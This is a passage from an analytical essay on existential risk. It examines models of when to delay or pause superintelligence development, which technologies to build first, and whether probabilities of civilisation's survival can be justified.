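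Biology may be an early case. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, an AI model of genomes. Since the institute released the model openly, Nielsen thinks people could easily undo this precaution by training it further. He also describes a study in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars to make an open language model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. These cases show that safeguards can be weak, but not how much stronger slower progress would have made them.

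The same limitation affects the reassuring examples. Flying became safer over 50 years, but we don't know what would have happened if the industry had developed twice as fast. To estimate n, researchers would need to compare similar technologies developed at different speeds and count accidents or near misses. Even then, they would have to rely on accidents that humanity survived. Engineers can improve aircraft after a crash, but nobody would be able to apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe.

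Different technologies may also have different values of the exponent n. If vaccines have a low exponent and new weapons a high one, delaying only the weapons might be better than changing the speed of both.

### Will the time of perils end?

The worked illustration assumes that civilisation will be safe once it gets through the dangerous period. This assumption is the time of perils hypothesis, which Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord have supported in some form. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree about the earlier literature.

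The value of reducing this century's risk depends heavily on whether later centuries will be safer. If civilisation faces a one in six risk of ending in every century, it can expect to survive five more centuries on average, and completely removing this century's risk would raise that to six. But if the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in each century after, removing this century's risk raises the average from about 8,300 centuries to 10,000. Thorstad uses reasoning of this kind to argue that reducing a high risk is enormously valuable only if the danger is also temporary.

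For civilisation to have an even chance of surviving another million years, the annual risk of its destruction would have to average less than one in 1.4 million. Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 2,600 times higher. Better technology and wiser governments might reduce the risk that much, but a general hope that humanity will become more responsible is not an explanation of how they would do it.

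Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people will pay for safety as they grow rich. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current one avoids his criticism. The model supplies a mechanism, which many statements of the hypothesis lack. But the hazard falls slowly in their simulation, eventually by about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The model also replaces the world's governments with a single planner who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show whether rival states would choose the same policy.

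Another reply is that space settlements would protect civilisation because no single disaster could reach them all. This is plausible for a pandemic or a supervolcano once the settlements can support themselves. It is less convincing for a hostile AI or a war between settlements, because the AI or the weapons might be able to travel between planets.

Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that the danger will ever end. He argues that any society that keeps discovering things will keep discovering new threats, so it must solve the problem of safety repeatedly. Even if AI systems replaced humanity, they would have to worry about their own successors. Deutsch told Harris he finds it plausible both that people will learn to stabilise civilisation indefinitely and that they won't. He said it is rational to fear failure because otherwise people won't work hard enough to prevent it.

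In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, if the hazard eventually falls to almost nothing, faster progress gets us there sooner. If it doesn't, civilisation is doomed at any speed, but speed can still affect how long it lasts. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year for the next 100 years and then 0.4% a year forever, because of a technology that people invent a century from now. Civilisation can expect to last about 295 more years. If people double the speed of progress and invent the technology in 50 years, that falls to about 274 years.

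## When does it pay to delay a dangerous technology, and what should be built first?

Nobody controls the speed of all technological progress, but a government or a company can sometimes delay a single technology. Delay gives people time to make the technology safer, but it also leaves civilisation exposed for longer to any danger the technology would remove.

### Binder's condition

The simplest model of this trade-off, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), concerns a technology, such as superintelligence, that might destroy civilisation at launch but would protect it from everything else if the launch went well. Before the launch, civilisation faces a background hazard of δ a year from war, pathogens and other dangers.

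Let q(t) be the chance that a launch at time t is safe. Civilisation has to last until the launch and then get through it, so its chance of survival is

S(t) = e^(−δt) × q(t)

Waiting a little longer, by dt, raises q by q′(t)·dt and loses a fraction δ·dt of the survival probability. Waiting therefore pays as long as

q′(t) / q(t) > δ

The left-hand side is the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch. People should wait while it exceeds the background hazard, and launch when the two are equal.

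Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk, and safety work reduces that risk continuously at 10% a year, to 0.2 × e^(−0.1t) after t years. The chance of a safe launch starts at 80%, and waiting initially raises it by about two percentage points a year, a proportional gain of 2.5%. This proportional gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the background hazard δ when the launch risk reaches δ/(δ + 0.1).

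With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that point comes after 30 years, when the launch risk is about 1%. With a hazard of 1% a year, it comes after 8 years, when the launch risk is about 9%.

| Wait before launch | Survival, 0.1% background hazard | Survival, 1% background hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 90% | 84% |
| 30 years | 96% | 73% |
| 100 years | 90% | 37% |

A delay that is right for one level of background hazard can be worse than no delay at another. If people wait 30 years because they think the background hazard is 0.1% when it is really 1%, they lower the chance of survival from 80% to 73%.

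The speed of safety work affects both how long to wait and how much launch risk to accept at the end of the wait, while the present launch risk affects only the length of the wait. If the launch risk shrank by only 1% a year, waiting would never be worthwhile with a 1% background hazard, but with a 0.1% hazard the best wait would be 79 years. If the launch risk shrank ten times as fast as in the table, the best wait with a 0.1% hazard would be five years. The best wait is longest when safety work is slow but still useful, and Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model.

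The condition compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can miss a better date further off. If safety researchers need an instrument that will take ten years to build, a fifteen-year delay might help a great deal even if a one-year delay would not help at all.

The assumption of a constant background hazard also matters. A constant hazard eventually destroys civilisation, so people should launch at some point however dangerous the technology is. But if the hazard would fall by itself, and the remaining background risk added up to a 5% chance of catastrophe, a launch with a risk above 5% would never improve the chance of survival.

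Governments may also apply the condition to their own survival rather than civilisation's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put the hazard to itself at 1% a year, even if the hazard to civilisation is only 0.1%. It would then launch the technology at a risk of 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

### Survival of people or of civilisation

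Bostrom's 2026 paper, which compares superintelligence to risky surgery, has a similar model with a different aim. He maximises the life expectancy of people now alive. That is how he gets his 97% threshold for launching now rather than never. When people can choose the date, the best wait in his model is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the launch risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The average person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1/40, or 2.5%) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the logarithm is negative, people should launch at once. For the 20% launch risk falling at 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about three and a half months.

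| Launch risk today | Best wait for people now alive | For civilisation, 1% hazard | For civilisation, 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 years | 8 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 39 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 22 years | 44 years |

Bostrom's formula is almost the same as Binder's condition with a hazard of 2.5% a year, which is about the rate at which individuals die. Civilisation outlives individuals, so in this example people who care only about their own lives should accept a launch risk of about 19%, while anyone trying to maximise civilisation's chance of survival should wait until the risk falls to 9% or 1%.

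Several of Bostrom's refinements change the length of the wait. If people value future years 3% less for each year of waiting, the best delay in the first row rises to about two and a half years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. Doubling the quality of life after the launch shortens the delay. The delay is longer if people value each additional year less than the one before, since few would then accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

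These refinements all leave out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology included them, and that when they are included, even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

### Objections to counting only the living

Häggström argues that Bostrom's model measures the wrong thing even for people now alive, because it counts only years of good life and many people also want humanity to continue. He thinks it would be an unattractive kind of paternalism to tell them they are confused about what they really want when that means accepting a large chance of killing everyone. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

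Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date overall. He had also planned to analyse the best timing for humanity's long-run survival, but left this out because the paper was already long, and says he might never do it. In the discussion that followed, he defended working out the consequences of one moral view at a time, as several of his earlier papers had done for the opposite view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

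That may describe governments fairly, but even modest concern for the future changes the result a lot. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the 20% example, they could then wait between ten and eleven years instead of three and a half months, and the risk at launch would be 7% instead of 19%.

Another objection to the 97% threshold is that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live 1,400 years in both cases. This follows from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Yet the certain deaths would be better for civilisation than the gamble, because roughly 250 million people would be left who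 could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. A dislike of inequality could explain why the mass killing seems worse, but not why the gamble would be acceptable.

The model also has only two outcomes, early death and very long life, so it leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, such as a small group using superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom does consider slower routes to longer lives. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

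### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, summarises his model and extends it. A planner can run an AI that makes consumption grow at g a year but carries an extinction risk of h a year. After T years, the planner switches it off for good. Welfare is proportional to

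e^(−hT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c. Running the AI for longer pays until

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / h

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. It is about six today, according to American surveys, and it rises as people get richer. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the planner should stop when the multiple reaches ten.

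How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table applies the rule to four values of γ, including 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate.

| γ | Time running the AI | Final consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
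| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

If the AI's risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner would stop at a multiple of five. The multiple is already six, so the planner would never switch the AI on.

The results differ even more if AI could make consumption infinite. When γ is 1, the value of consumption has no upper limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year of life only from six units to seven, so the planner would reject a one-off risk above one in seven. This comparison leaves out the growth people would enjoy without AI. Bostrom notes that the planner accepts far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. This is because extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption does.

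Jones's planner weighs survival against consumption. In this model, AI brings wealth but no protection, so civilisation's chance of survival is highest if nobody ever uses it. Making the AI safer can lower that chance, because the planner then runs it for longer. If its yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.9%, the total risk rises from 33% to 37% when γ is 1 and from 4.4% to 4.8% when γ is 2. The planner is still better off in both cases, because the extra consumption is worth the extra risk.

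Houlden adds ordinary economic growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. This weakens the case for running it, and in one example cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. He also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only when extra consumption loses its value slowly, and even then only if the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In his other cases, postponing growth reduces welfare more than the lower risk improves it. Houlden later found an error in his calculation of the best length for a pause, but the correction doesn't concern the six-month results.

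### Pausing early or late

In his more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from the time after, when developers have a system but haven't deployed it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second period, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. These rapid gains might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He recommends a pause before wide deployment, often lasting between a few months and a few years, and in some cases he would speed up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

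He also lets developers test the system as they go. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In the model, a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, usually finds that an early pause is better. His model covers an 18-month period of rapid progress that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental tasks. It takes its risk of catastrophe at full speed, 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The value of pausing for a month, measured as a reduction in cumulative risk, is

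m × A − w

where A is the cumulative risk still to come, m is the fraction by which a month's safety work reduces it, and w is the risk from existing systems during that month.

At the start of the period, A is 1.39, m is about 0.086 and w is 0.002, so the value is 0.117. A one-month pause would raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 28%. The value then falls, because the systems already in use become more dangerous and less risk remains for new knowledge to prevent. After nearly 16 months, a pause with the usual amount of safety work does more harm than good.

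The effect of the pause depends heavily on what developers do during it. The table uses Gan's formula for a one-year pause at the start of the period.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All of it serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the share that was improving AI | 15% |

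The second row is below 75% because, under the model's assumptions, some learning continues even with no computing power dedicated to it. If nobody learned anything, the pause would only add to the risk. The 40% is an assumption, since Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement about such a pause.

An early pause works well in this model because what researchers learn from weak systems still helps protect people from strong ones. Gan also tries a version in which half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period and safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves. In that version, the best time to start the year-long pause is just after nine months, but this beats starting immediately by only three percentage points. Bostrom and Gan therefore disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn before they have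 the most dangerous system, which nobody has measured.

Uncertainty about safety research also limits what a regulator can promise. Gan considers a rule that caps the risk at roughly 1% a month and allows no more than a year's delay, because a rival country might otherwise catch up. A regulator can't keep to both limits unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes. He finds a plan that works at 69%, in which developers work only on safety for a year, then resume their original path and devote all the computing power it doesn't need to safety. This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

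### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI, though not halt it completely, so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that "even an extra year or two", if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted outside evaluators working within each company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination.

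Under Binder's condition, a two-year delay can improve the chance of survival even if it reduces the launch risk only slightly. If the launch risk is 20% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the delay has to bring the launch risk below 19.8%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, it has to bring the launch risk below 18.4%. To raise the life expectancy of people now alive, which is Bostrom's aim, it has to bring the launch risk below 16%. Safety work that shrinks the risk at 10% a year would bring it to 16.4% in two years. That is low enough to improve civilisation's chance of survival at either background hazard, but slightly too high to raise the life expectancy of people now alive.

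The risk would fall as much as Amodei claims only if safety work became much faster. It would have to shrink at about 35% a year to halve in two years. He thinks this is possible because current models contain many clues about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The same reasoning explains why he didn't support the call for a pause in 2023. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports his view that the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people significantly. On that view, researchers would have learned less from pausing then.

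Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

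The two positions are partly compatible, because a two-year delay could be well worth having without making the risk very small. To cut the risk from 20% to 1% in two years, safety work would have to remove more than three-quarters of the remaining risk each year. If it removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the same reduction would take almost 30 years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger of building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. This is consistent with the timing models, in which the launch risk falls because people work on safety, and a delay without that work has only drawbacks. But Amodei runs a company that profits from building AI, which is a reason to want independent evidence for his estimate of how much a short delay would achieve.

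### Why a pause might fail

The models assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models two rival countries and works out when each would do better by pausing. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, both choose to pause out of self-interest. At lower risks, the country in front may want to pause because it expects to win anyway, while the country behind still prefers to race and close the gap. An agreement then has to give the country behind some other reason to stop.

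Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement system, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But it can't last long, because he estimates the current lead at a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer, but it might outlast its purpose or exempt military projects. An international ban could cover those projects too, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if it turned out to be a mistake.

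Some of the failures he lists would reduce the safety gained from each year of delay. Companies might spend time complying with badly designed rules instead of solving real problems. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that would have helped. If warnings went unheeded and no disaster followed, the people who gave them could lose credibility. Other failures would raise the background hazard. For example, a pause might cause a recession and make countries more willing to fight over what they have.

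Suppose a pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10% if everyone observed it, but raise it to 30% if work moved to secret and less careful laboratories. If we ignore the background hazard, the pause improves the chance of survival only when it is more likely than not to hold.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Those in charge might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, and later leaders could have their own reasons for delay. In Binder's model the background hazard is constant, so a permanent delay eventually ends in catastrophe. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the 30-year wait is better than launching now as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below 17%. With a hazard of 1% a year, the 8-year wait is better only if that chance is below 5%. Starting a pause in the more dangerous world therefore requires much more confidence that it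 will end.

### Building the defence first

A delay is more useful if people build something protective in the meantime. This is the idea behind differential technology development. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend people against its effects, and technologies that provide the same benefits with less danger. For gene therapy that uses engineered viruses, these might be a virus that cannot reproduce, a sensor that detects escaped viruses, and a treatment that needs no virus.

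Suppose a technology has a 20% risk of causing an existential catastrophe, or 5% if a defence already exists, and that building the defence has a 2% risk of its own. The chance of surviving both is

dangerous technology first: 0.80 × 0.98 = 78%

defence first: 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%

People build the same two things in both cases, but the order changes the chance of survival by 15 percentage points. The defence carries the same risk in either order, so that risk doesn't affect which order is better. It matters only if people could do without the defence. Building the dangerous technology alone gives an 80% chance of survival, so the defence is worth building first as long as its own risk is below about 16%.

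Waiting for the defence exposes civilisation to the background hazard for longer if the dangerous technology would also end that hazard, as in Binder's model. It would be worth waiting up to about 150 years if the hazard is 0.1% a year, but only up to about 15 years if it is 1%.

The same reasoning can favour building a dangerous technology early. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% risk whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 10% risk without superintelligence and 1% with it. The chance of survival is 79% if superintelligence comes first and 72% if nanotechnology does. This argument is only about order, so it doesn't show that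 people should build superintelligence before they have made it as safe as they can.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar test to decide what people should work on now. It recommends focusing on dangers that will arrive before superintelligence can help with them, such as an AI takeover or highly destructive new weapons, and on problems that people can solve only during a limited period. It gives nanotechnology lower priority because that will probably come late. It also recommends getting helpful superintelligence earlier if this doesn't increase other catastrophic risks.

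### When the defence is also a weapon

All of this assumes that people can tell which technology is the defence, but many technologies can both reduce danger and add to it. A vaccine protects people from a pathogen, but an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers can release that pathogen with less fear. A missile shield can save cities, but a rival nuclear power that expects the shield to work soon may be tempted to attack before it does. Methods for making AI follow instructions can prevent accidents, but they can also make AI more profitable, which may speed up its development. Gan leaves this last effect out of his calculations.

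Whether to build an unproven defence first depends on how much harm it could do as well as how likely it is to work. If the defence in the example would be useless when it failed, leaving the technology's risk at 20%, it is worth building first as long as it has at least an 11% chance of working. But if a failed defence would help attackers and raise the technology's risk to 40%, it needs at least a 62% chance of working.

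People will often have to decide what to delay and what to build first before anyone has invented the weapon, and the most useful defence may come from research that nobody thought of as defensive. Broad protections are attractive because they don't depend on predicting a particular threat. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, especially those that don't require a powerful central authority. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would make many airborne diseases, natural or engineered, spread less easily, and filters are of little use to an attacker. It would do nothing against diseases that spread through food or insects, and for those people may have to choose between riskier defences.

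## Can probabilities of survival be justified at all?

To choose which defence to build first, people have to judge research that nobody has done yet. Deutsch thinks nobody can put odds on how such research will turn out, and so nobody can put odds on civilisation's survival either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such odds in principle, but they think the existing estimates for AI are too poor for governments to use.

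A critic of survival probabilities could be claiming that no true value exists, that no estimate is reliable, or that no estimate can justify coercion. Someone who thinks probability is only a degree of belief doesn't think there is a true value, but she might still find her own credence useful. A sceptic might think that a true value exists but that nobody can estimate it accurately. Someone who trusted the estimates completely could still deny that a government has the right to close laboratories because of them.

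### Popper's argument

Deutsch's argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against what he called historicism, the idea that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict humanity's future. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes Popper's summary and uses it to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among our most important moral tasks. The argument is given below as it applies to survival, with a final step that Deutsch adds.

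1. Whether civilisation survives depends heavily on what people discover.
2. People can't know today what they will discover only later.
3. So nobody can predict whether civilisation will survive.
4. Nor can anybody calculate the probability that it will.

Deutsch illustrated the first two steps for Walker with the history of energy. Scientists in 1900 had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could supply power, so no forecast of energy production could have included nuclear power stations. If a time traveller had told them about nuclear power, they might have predicted that the world would soon need much less fossil fuel and that the climate wouldn't warm. They would still have been wrong, because they couldn't have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

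Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition: anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. A professor who tells his students that they won't know the answers to the questions they can't answer hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, logic alone doesn't show that people will make discoveries we can't foresee. The article considers it likely that they will, and the last few centuries support that view, but the second step then becomes a matter of evidence and degree. Some people, for example, expected television before anyone knew how to build it.

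Popper's argument rules out social prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and he allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. A probability of survival under a stated policy has that conditional form. But we can't tell from the policy what people will discover while they follow it.

### From no prediction to no probability

We can give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads without being able to predict the toss, so Popper's conclusion about prediction doesn't rule out probabilities. This is why Deutsch needs the fourth step. In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge will significantly affect it. Zender adds that people in 1900 had never thought of the internet, so they didn't consider it unlikely.

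We can't list the inventions of the next century in advance. A person forecasting survival doesn't have to, because she needs odds on only two outcomes, survival and existential catastrophe. But without that list, she can't calculate those odds by adding up the chances of every route to each outcome.

Life insurers show that the fourth step is too strong as a general rule. How many of today's 40-year-olds will die in the next thirty years depends partly on drugs that nobody has invented, yet insurers sell thirty-year policies and usually make money. They can do this because they have records of millions of deaths and of how quickly medicine has improved. Deutsch could reply that those records work only because we understand the process behind them. He told Walker that frequencies give us probabilities when we have a good explanation of the underlying physical process, and usually mislead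 us otherwise. We have neither millions of cases nor an explanation of that kind for civilisation's survival.

Masrani distinguishes laws from trends. Physical laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect. But trends stop, which is why a child who grows one foot in her first year and two in her second won't be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks people who forecast superintelligence mistake trends, such as the growth of computing power, for laws.

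Max Daniel, whose comments Masrani summarises, replied that climate change and AI differ "in degree, not in kind". The temperature in 2100 depends on physics, but also on how good batteries become and whether people learn to remove carbon dioxide cheaply. Climate scientists handle this by predicting the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions, which they can do because the link from emissions to warming is mostly physics. We know of no scientific law that links a given AI policy to the chance of survival. Daniel's comparison therefore shows that forecasts can cover questions that physics alone can't settle, but not that they work as well for AI as for climate.

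### What the asteroid exception covers

Deutsch accepts odds of an impact for asteroids from the asteroid belt, whose movements we can explain. He does not accept them for objects from the Oort cloud (a distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system) or from elsewhere in the galaxy. He told Walker that nobody knows those odds and that there is no way of estimating them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same exception and explain the calculation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Researchers then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

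This gives the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes. Deutsch points out that even the orbit of Mars is predictable only on that condition, because people might one day want to move the planet and learn how. The pseudonymous blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can reliably estimate the chance that a dinosaur-killing asteroid is heading for us, but not the chance that we would deflect it. So even in Deutsch's best case, the probability of *survival* depends partly on future knowledge. This hardly matters when collisions are rare, because the risk can't exceed the chance of a collision. We have no such upper limit for dangers that people have yet to invent.

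### Knight on risk and uncertainty

*Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), by the economist Frank Knight, gives the classic account of odds that nobody can measure. Knight used *risk* for cases where people can work out the odds, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases too unlike one another to group and count, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed.

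In these terms, asteroid impacts are a risk, and engineered pathogens and superintelligence are mostly uncertainty. Accidental nuclear war is a mixture of the two, because military records show how often false alarms occur but not how often a president would launch missiles in response.

Knight described business people facing uncertainty as forming an estimate, judging how far to trust it, and then acting. He attributed profit to uncertainty, since competition removes any special reward for bearing risks that everyone can calculate and insure against. His distinction between risk and uncertainty shows that survival estimates lack the backing that an insurer's figures have, but it doesn't settle whether people can sensibly express such judgements as numbers.

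### Choices that reveal beliefs

The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that they could, because people reveal how strongly they believe something by what they are willing to do about it. In his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), he imagined reaching a crossroads and thinking, without being sure, that one of the roads is the right one. He sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. How far he would go to ask shows how confident he is:

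credence = 1 − (largest cost he would pay to ask) / (cost of taking the wrong road)

If the wrong road would waste an hour of a traveller's time and he would spend at most 15 minutes going to ask the way, his credence that he has chosen the right road is 1 − 15/60, or 75%.

A government that rejects a cheap precaution against engineered pathogens is acting as if the danger were small or the precaution useless, even if its ministers refuse to give a probability. The statistician Leonard Savage made this idea precise in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that a person whose choices obey certain rules of consistency chooses as though she had a definite probability for every event and a definite value for every outcome.

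Extinction violates one of Savage's assumptions. His method separates a person's beliefs from her values by using prizes that are worth the same whatever happens. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in a 1971 letter to him that a prize's value can depend on what happens. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation might bet on her survival just because money would mean little to him if she died. Bets on extinction are the extreme case because they can't pay out.

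We can avoid this problem by asking which risk someone would remove instead of which bet she would take. Suppose an asteroid has a known 1% chance of ending civilisation this century, and a planner can remove either that danger or all the danger from engineered pathogens. If the two dangers are independent and she values the two options equally, her credence that pathogens will end civilisation this century is also 1%. If she would rather remove the pathogen risk, her credence is higher. She doesn't have to collect winnings after a catastrophe, and the value she puts on survival doesn't affect the comparison.

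Credences about survival can have a clear meaning and still be inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that the rules of probability let us calculate new probabilities from old ones but almost never supply the initial ones. Two planners could therefore both be consistent even if one gave civilisation a 1% chance of survival and the other 99%.

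Walker told Deutsch that Savage thought his theory sensible only in "small worlds", where people can consider the consequences of their choices before acting, and not in "large worlds", where they have to deal with problems as they arise. A century of unknown inventions is an extreme case of a large world.

People don't always choose as Savage's rules require, either. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. No single set of credences fits both choices. Savage's followers regard this combination of choices as a mistake. Others think it reasonable to prefer known odds to unknown ones. If they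 are right, we might not be able to infer a single probability of survival from a careful person's choices.

### Does naming a number concede the argument?

Deutsch also objects to how people use these numbers in debate. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he describes someone asking for your probability that AI will destroy humanity. If you say zero or one, you are claiming that no evidence could ever change your mind. If you say anything else, even one in a million, the questioner replies that this is far too high a risk of human extinction, and that you must do everything she asks, whatever the sacrifice.

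This is a good reason to reject the questioner's reply, but her mistake is assuming that her own demands carry no existential risk, not using the figure of one in a million. Suppose a ban on AI would remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction but add a two-in-a-million risk of permanent dictatorship. The ban would then lower the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, however terrible extinction may be. Someone who names a small probability concedes only that the danger exists, not that any particular policy would reduce it.

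The psychologist Steven Pinker defended numerical credences in the same conversation. He called them a kind of "cognitive hygiene", because a person who has to state a number, and perhaps bet on it, is less likely to be carried away by a vivid story or to ignore basic rules of probability. He had been following a market on whether Harvard's president would have to resign by the end of the year. The price moved when relevant things happened, and he thought it meaningful even though the event could happen only once. (She resigned on 2 January 2024.)

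Deutsch agreed that prediction markets are useful, but said they reward knowledge rather than feelings. He once bought Apple shares when everybody expected the company to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something others didn't. He also doubted that betting makes people more careful, since gamblers at roulette tables and racecourses cling to their expectations while losing all their money.

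Pinker's evidence comes from questions whose answers people live to see, and the record on those questions supports him more than Deutsch. But Pinker also said that giving a probability may be unreasonable in cases of "spectacular ignorance", where people are in effect picking at random, and he left open whether there is any basis for giving one for extinction caused by AI. On that question, he and Deutsch may be closer than their general views on probability suggest.

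Deutsch's wording leaves some doubt about what he is denying. He told Walker and Pinker that arguing about what is in somebody's mind has nothing to do with "the real probability, which is unknowable", which suggests that a true value exists but cannot be known. The passage that Zender quotes is likewise about what explanations can predict. Neither remark shows that there is nothing to estimate. We find a probability of 50% useful for a coin toss, even though a physicist who thought the laws of nature were deterministic might say that the true chance of heads, like the true chance of survival, is already either zero or one.

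### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates

A forecaster who wants a government to act has to convince people who don't share her hunches. Narayanan and Kapoor think she can do this only by pointing to similar past cases, reasoning from a trusted theory, or relying on her own judgement and track record.

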